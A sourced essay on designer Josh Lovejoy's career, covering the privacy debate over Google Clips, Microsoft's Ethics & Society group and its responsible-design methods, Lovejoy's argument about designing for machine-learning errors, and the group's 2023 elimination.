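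Privacy complaints began before the camera went on sale. Elon Musk tweeted that it "doesn't even *seem* innocent". In VentureBeat's *Could the Google Clips camera be used to spy on you* (2017), security specialist Chris Roberts questioned how well the device would resist hackers. Dan Lohrmann, another security specialist, asked what would happen if people left it in locker rooms and whether someone it had filmed could demand that the owner delete the video. Google's product manager, Juston Payne, replied that Clips looked like a camera, stored its clips locally, and would erase them if an unfamiliar phone tried to connect.

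Payne's reply mostly dealt with theft and hidden filming. It didn't resolve the question of consent, because on-device processing protects the owner's files but doesn't give a visitor any say in being recorded. Fowler praised Google for keeping the data on the device but noted that the warning light was small. Stevie Chancellor's objection that user-centred design can neglect people other than the user also applies to the camera.

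In The Week's *The disturbing acceptance of Google's new 'smart' camera*, Navneet Alang criticised reviewers for rarely asking whether the product should exist. Alang argued that adding cameras to homes makes people feel that every moment is available for recording, and that smarter cameras would inevitably strengthen surveillance. Alang also suspected that Google wanted to gather data, but Google told Fowler that it didn't use people's recordings, or their choices about which to keep, to improve its algorithms. This protected privacy, but it also meant that Google gave up thousands of owners' judgements about their own families, which could have corrected for the raters' unfamiliarity with the people they watched.

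### Withdrawal from sale

Clips was on sale for less than 20 months. Google confirmed on 16 October 2019 that it had removed the camera from its store, according to Engadget's *Google discontinues Clips, the AI-powered camera you forgot about* (2019). The article also noted that users had called the camera unpredictable and unreliable. 9to5Google's *RIP Google Clips, you weird little automatic camera* (2019) said most reviewers had thought it was too expensive. Neither outlet reported sales figures or a reason from Google.

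Software support for Clips ended on 31 December 2021. Google said it would then remove the Clips app from the app stores, and that the camera could not work without it. Existing copies would keep working until the owner deleted them or a phone update broke them. Lovejoy had written that the hardware, intelligence and content "ultimately belong to you and you alone." That was a fair description of the recordings, but the camera depended on Google's app.

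The withdrawal alone is weak evidence against Lovejoy's method. The price, short battery life or picture quality could have made even a well-designed camera fail, and no team working differently had made a similar camera for comparison. The process found problems before launch, including the confusing movie and the missing button. The reviews are more informative because they identify problems the process failed to fix. Tests with users' own content had helped the team simplify the app, but unpredictable recording remained a common complaint, and only a working model could show how serious it was.

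The reviews also raise doubts about how much people needed Clips. Eadicicco, who owned two cats, had trouble remembering to use it and found few occasions when it was better than a phone. Parents may have had more use for it. ZDNet's reviewer, quoted in 9to5Google's roundup, learned to leave the camera alone and watch a basketball game, and came away with clips of a daughter playing. This was the experience Lovejoy had wanted to create, so the need was real for at least some people, though it may not have come up often enough to justify buying, charging and positioning a second camera.

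## Microsoft's Ethics & Society group and the return to Google

Lovejoy was at Google when the Clips camera went on sale in February 2018, and AWE lists him as a Microsoft manager for a panel on 31 May 2019. A biography that Net Literacy posted on 6 March 2019 still placed him at Google, so he may have changed jobs that spring. But the nonprofit was reposting text from his TEDx talk, and that text could have been many months old.

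His reason for moving is undocumented, but a change in his biography may hint at it. His Google and Microsoft biographies contain nearly the same sentence about how human-centered design can change the world. In the Google version, design should address people's unmet needs "instead of just technological opportunity", while in the Microsoft version it should address people's needs, "especially those at the margins". The new wording suits a job in ethics, and his fairness work had already moved him toward that field, but he may simply have adapted the text for a new employer.

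Lovejoy's AWE panel, "The Ethical Enterprise", also included speakers from the Latino Startup Alliance, Meow Wolf, Greenlight and Live in Their World. His remarks there are undocumented.

### A design group inside engineering

The group Lovejoy joined had grown out of a design job taken by its leader, Mira Lane, who had studied mathematics and computer science and worked as a developer, program manager and designer. In *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, a TWIML AI podcast interview that appears to date from 2018, Lane recalled taking a three-month sabbatical to make art and becoming uneasy about where technology was going. When Microsoft's AI and Research group then needed a design manager to help turn research into products, she took the job on condition that it included ethics. Ethics & Society took its later form in about April 2018, so it was at most a year or so old when Lovejoy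 arrived.

Microsoft sponsored the interview series, and Lane was describing her own group, so the interview is better evidence of what the group tried to do than of how well it worked.

Lane's staff worked in an engineering division that handled Microsoft's speech, language and vision technologies. The company also had a corporate AI advisory board called Aether. Lane thought a company needed both, because a corporate board alone could produce "PR speak", while engineering teams without one might make decisions that didn't follow any common principles. Ethics & Society applied the principles to real products and reported back on where they hadn't worked or hadn't covered a problem.

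Lane called the group's approach responsible innovation. She said it had five parts, although only four are distinct in her description:

- Anticipation: teams try to foresee how people might use a technology, including as part of a larger system.
- Reflection: teams examine their own biases, assumptions and motives for building the product.
- Inclusion: teams bring in people with different backgrounds, especially those who would object to the product.
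- Principles: teams check that their choices are deliberate and match the company's stated values.

Engineers already used threat modeling for security, to work out how an attacker might break into a system or overload it. Lane wanted them to ask just as routinely how someone could use a working system to hurt a person or a community. At the division's staff meetings, anyone who demonstrated a technology also had to show its "dark side", so that talking about harm would become normal.

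Lane, who led the group, also thought design had to change. Designers usually consider how one person uses a product, and she wanted them to consider how a whole community would respond to it. In Microsoft Design's *Responsible innovation*, she called this the next critical wave of design thinking and noted that traditional design schools don't teach ethics.

### One-star reviews and data sheets

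The group's best-known tool was a role-playing game called Judgment Call. Players choose one of Microsoft's ethical principles and a person the product affects, then imagine the one-star review that person would write. In Lane's example, a woman using voice recognition in a car complains that she had to yell and it still didn't recognize her. The team then records the problem and works on a fix.

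Judgment Call resembles the exercise in Lovejoy and Holbrook's guide in which a team imagines correcting an expert's mistakes, but it has the advantage that the reviewer doesn't have to be a customer. A visitor whom a Clips camera had filmed without permission could have written a one-star review of it. This partly answers Stevie Chancellor's objection that user-centered design overlooks people who aren't users. But the players are employees guessing at other people's complaints, and they can't write a review for someone they haven't thought of. Lane's group also employed researchers who interviewed people in the places where Microsoft planned to introduce a technology, which was a better way to find such people.

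The group used data sheets to address problems in the data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, had proposed these sheets. A data sheet records how a team collected a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. Lane compared it to a nutrition label. In a company as large as Microsoft, one team often wants to reuse another's data, and it could check the sheet to see whether it had the right to do so and what was missing from the data.

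This was difficult because the proposed data sheets were long and Lane's division collected an enormous amount of data. The group began by reviewing the collection methods and chose a minimum set of facts to build into the engineering systems, with more to follow. The interviewer, Sam Charrington, pointed out that several companies had published similar proposals but none had yet released the sheets for its own services. Lane said Microsoft was working on publishing what its facial recognition service was and wasn't good for.

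The group also taught designers about AI. In a two-day workshop, participants physically acted out a simple neural network and wrote Python code. Demand was high enough that the group repeated it every quarter, and engineers came too. Lane's workshop used the algorithms to give designers the feel for AI that Jodi Forlizzi thought they needed.

### Working with product teams

Lane said most of the group's work was confidential, but she described one case involving a meeting-room device that recognized who was present and transcribed what they said. The group's researchers interviewed people about it and found that a recording device changes how people behave in a meeting. The effect was larger for women, minorities and junior staff. Some people might talk less, especially if a manager was in the room.

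Charrington's first instinct was to hide the device so that it wouldn't affect anyone. Lane rejected the idea because it would create many problems of its own. The group instead asked the product team to design for privacy first and let people opt in. While the engineers were still building, the group also drew up several alternative designs, since a busy product team might not have time to do so. Lane did not say which design Microsoft chose.

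Opting in doesn't fully solve the problem the researchers found. A junior employee whose manager wants a transcript may not feel free to refuse, and an employee who does refuse draws attention to the refusal.

The group sometimes joined later in a product's development. In Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020), Lo, a product manager in Ethics & Society, described joining teams months into their work on a product and asking them to brainstorm all the harm it could do. Lo spent much of that year on Custom Voice, a Microsoft tool for making synthetic voices. Lovejoy and Holbrook had warned that an ML product is hard to change once a working model exists, so a review at that stage would have had less influence over the product's basic idea.

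Lovejoy's role in this work is mostly undocumented. Lane did not mention him in the interview, and some of the methods she described were probably in place before he joined. No source connects him with Judgment Call, the meeting-room device or Custom Voice.

The clearest description of his work accompanies *You're Not Solving the Problem You Think You're Solving*, an episode of a Microsoft video series. Lovejoy appeared as the group's design lead with Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Cognitive Services, Microsoft's ready-made AI tools for developers. They discussed how Ethics & Society worked with product teams and recommended measuring a system's inaccuracy as well as its accuracy throughout development. This resembles the guide's advice on errors, which suggests that Lovejoy brought his approach from Google.

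### "Designing AI With Purpose"

Lovejoy developed the point about errors in an essay that Machine Learning Times, a trade publication, carried under the title *When Are We Going to Start Designing AI With Purpose?* He probably wrote it while working at Microsoft, because he calls Rick Barraza a colleague, and Smart Design's *Ethical interactions* lists Barraza as principal design lead in Ethics & Society.

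Lovejoy argued that the technology industry had been slow to adapt to designing with AI. When an ML system gives an unexpected result, its makers tend to treat the result as a puzzle and believe that a clever enough algorithm will eventually produce something like objective truth. He blamed this partly on language. People talk about "machine-like efficiency" and expect machines to take precise measurements, but an ML system makes predictions "about how observations in the present overlap with patterns from the past."

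He called this an inversion of conventional software, in which programmers write the rules. A rule that a computer derives from examples may work very well and still fail on a case that differs from those examples.

The distinction affects what a designer has to do. In an invented example, a car's voice assistant is 90% confident that it has understood each of 1,000 commands, and its confidence is accurate. About 100 of its interpretations will be wrong, and the score can't show which ones. The designer therefore has to decide whether the assistant should act immediately or check with the driver first. Let *p* be its confidence, *C* the cost to the driver of a wrong action and *c* the cost of answering a question. If the driver's answer always settles the matter, checking is better when:

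*c* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

When the assistant is 90% confident, it should ask the user to confirm a command if a wrong action would be more than ten times as bad as an extra question. That is probably true of sending a private message to the wrong person, but not of playing the wrong song. An average accuracy of 90% can also hide a difference between groups. If half the commands come from men and half from women, the assistant could be right 95% of the time for men and 85% for women, so women would get three times as many errors.

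Lovejoy's claim that "machine learning doesn't produce data" is too strong. Engineers often use one model's predictions as training data for another, as the Clips team did when it trained a small model to imitate a larger one. This makes his warning more important, because the second model can learn the first one's mistakes as though they were facts.

Some errors can also be fixed. Google's drawing game failed to recognize high heels because it had too few examples of them, and collecting more helped. In programming, a computer can often test a model's answer by running the code, which can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the user. Lovejoy's argument is strongest where no such test exists or where people disagree about the right answer. Most of his examples are cases like these, including judgments about which photographs are good and which articles are interesting.

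### Back to Google

Lovejoy was still head of design for Ethics & Society when he recorded a nearly 90-minute interview with Helen and Dave Edwards, who run the Artificiality podcast. They introduced him as perhaps the most experienced person in human-centered AI design and first asked why such design matters so much in working with AI. The published notes do not include his answers.

By the time the episode came out on 29 June 2021, Lovejoy had returned to Google as a UX manager in its Privacy & Data Protection Office, according to the Artificiality Institute. His reason for returning is undocumented.

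Privacy was a natural subject for him after the arguments over Clips, but what he worked on in the privacy office is unknown. The podcast notes are the latest known record of his career, so it is unclear whether he still works at Google.

### The end of Ethics & Society

Microsoft cut the group more than a year after Lovejoy had left. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the group was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and most of the others moved to different parts of Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

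Microsoft said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. Over six years it had added people to its product teams and to its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and it said they were all accountable for putting its principles into practice. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) took this to mean that the product teams now had plenty of people with that responsibility.

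This arrangement has some merit, since Lane had wanted every engineer to ask how a product could go wrong, and a central team of 30 could not attend every design meeting at Microsoft. But one former employee told Platformer that people would read the company's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job had been to show them.

Microsoft's explanation also leaves out the reason one of its own executives gave. In a recorded meeting after the October cuts, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the group that many of its members were moving because the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Under that pressure, someone whose job is to ship a product may find it harder to ask for a delay than someone on a separate team.

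In 2022 the Ethics & Society group wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The group had found in tests that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for that artist. Employees said Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.
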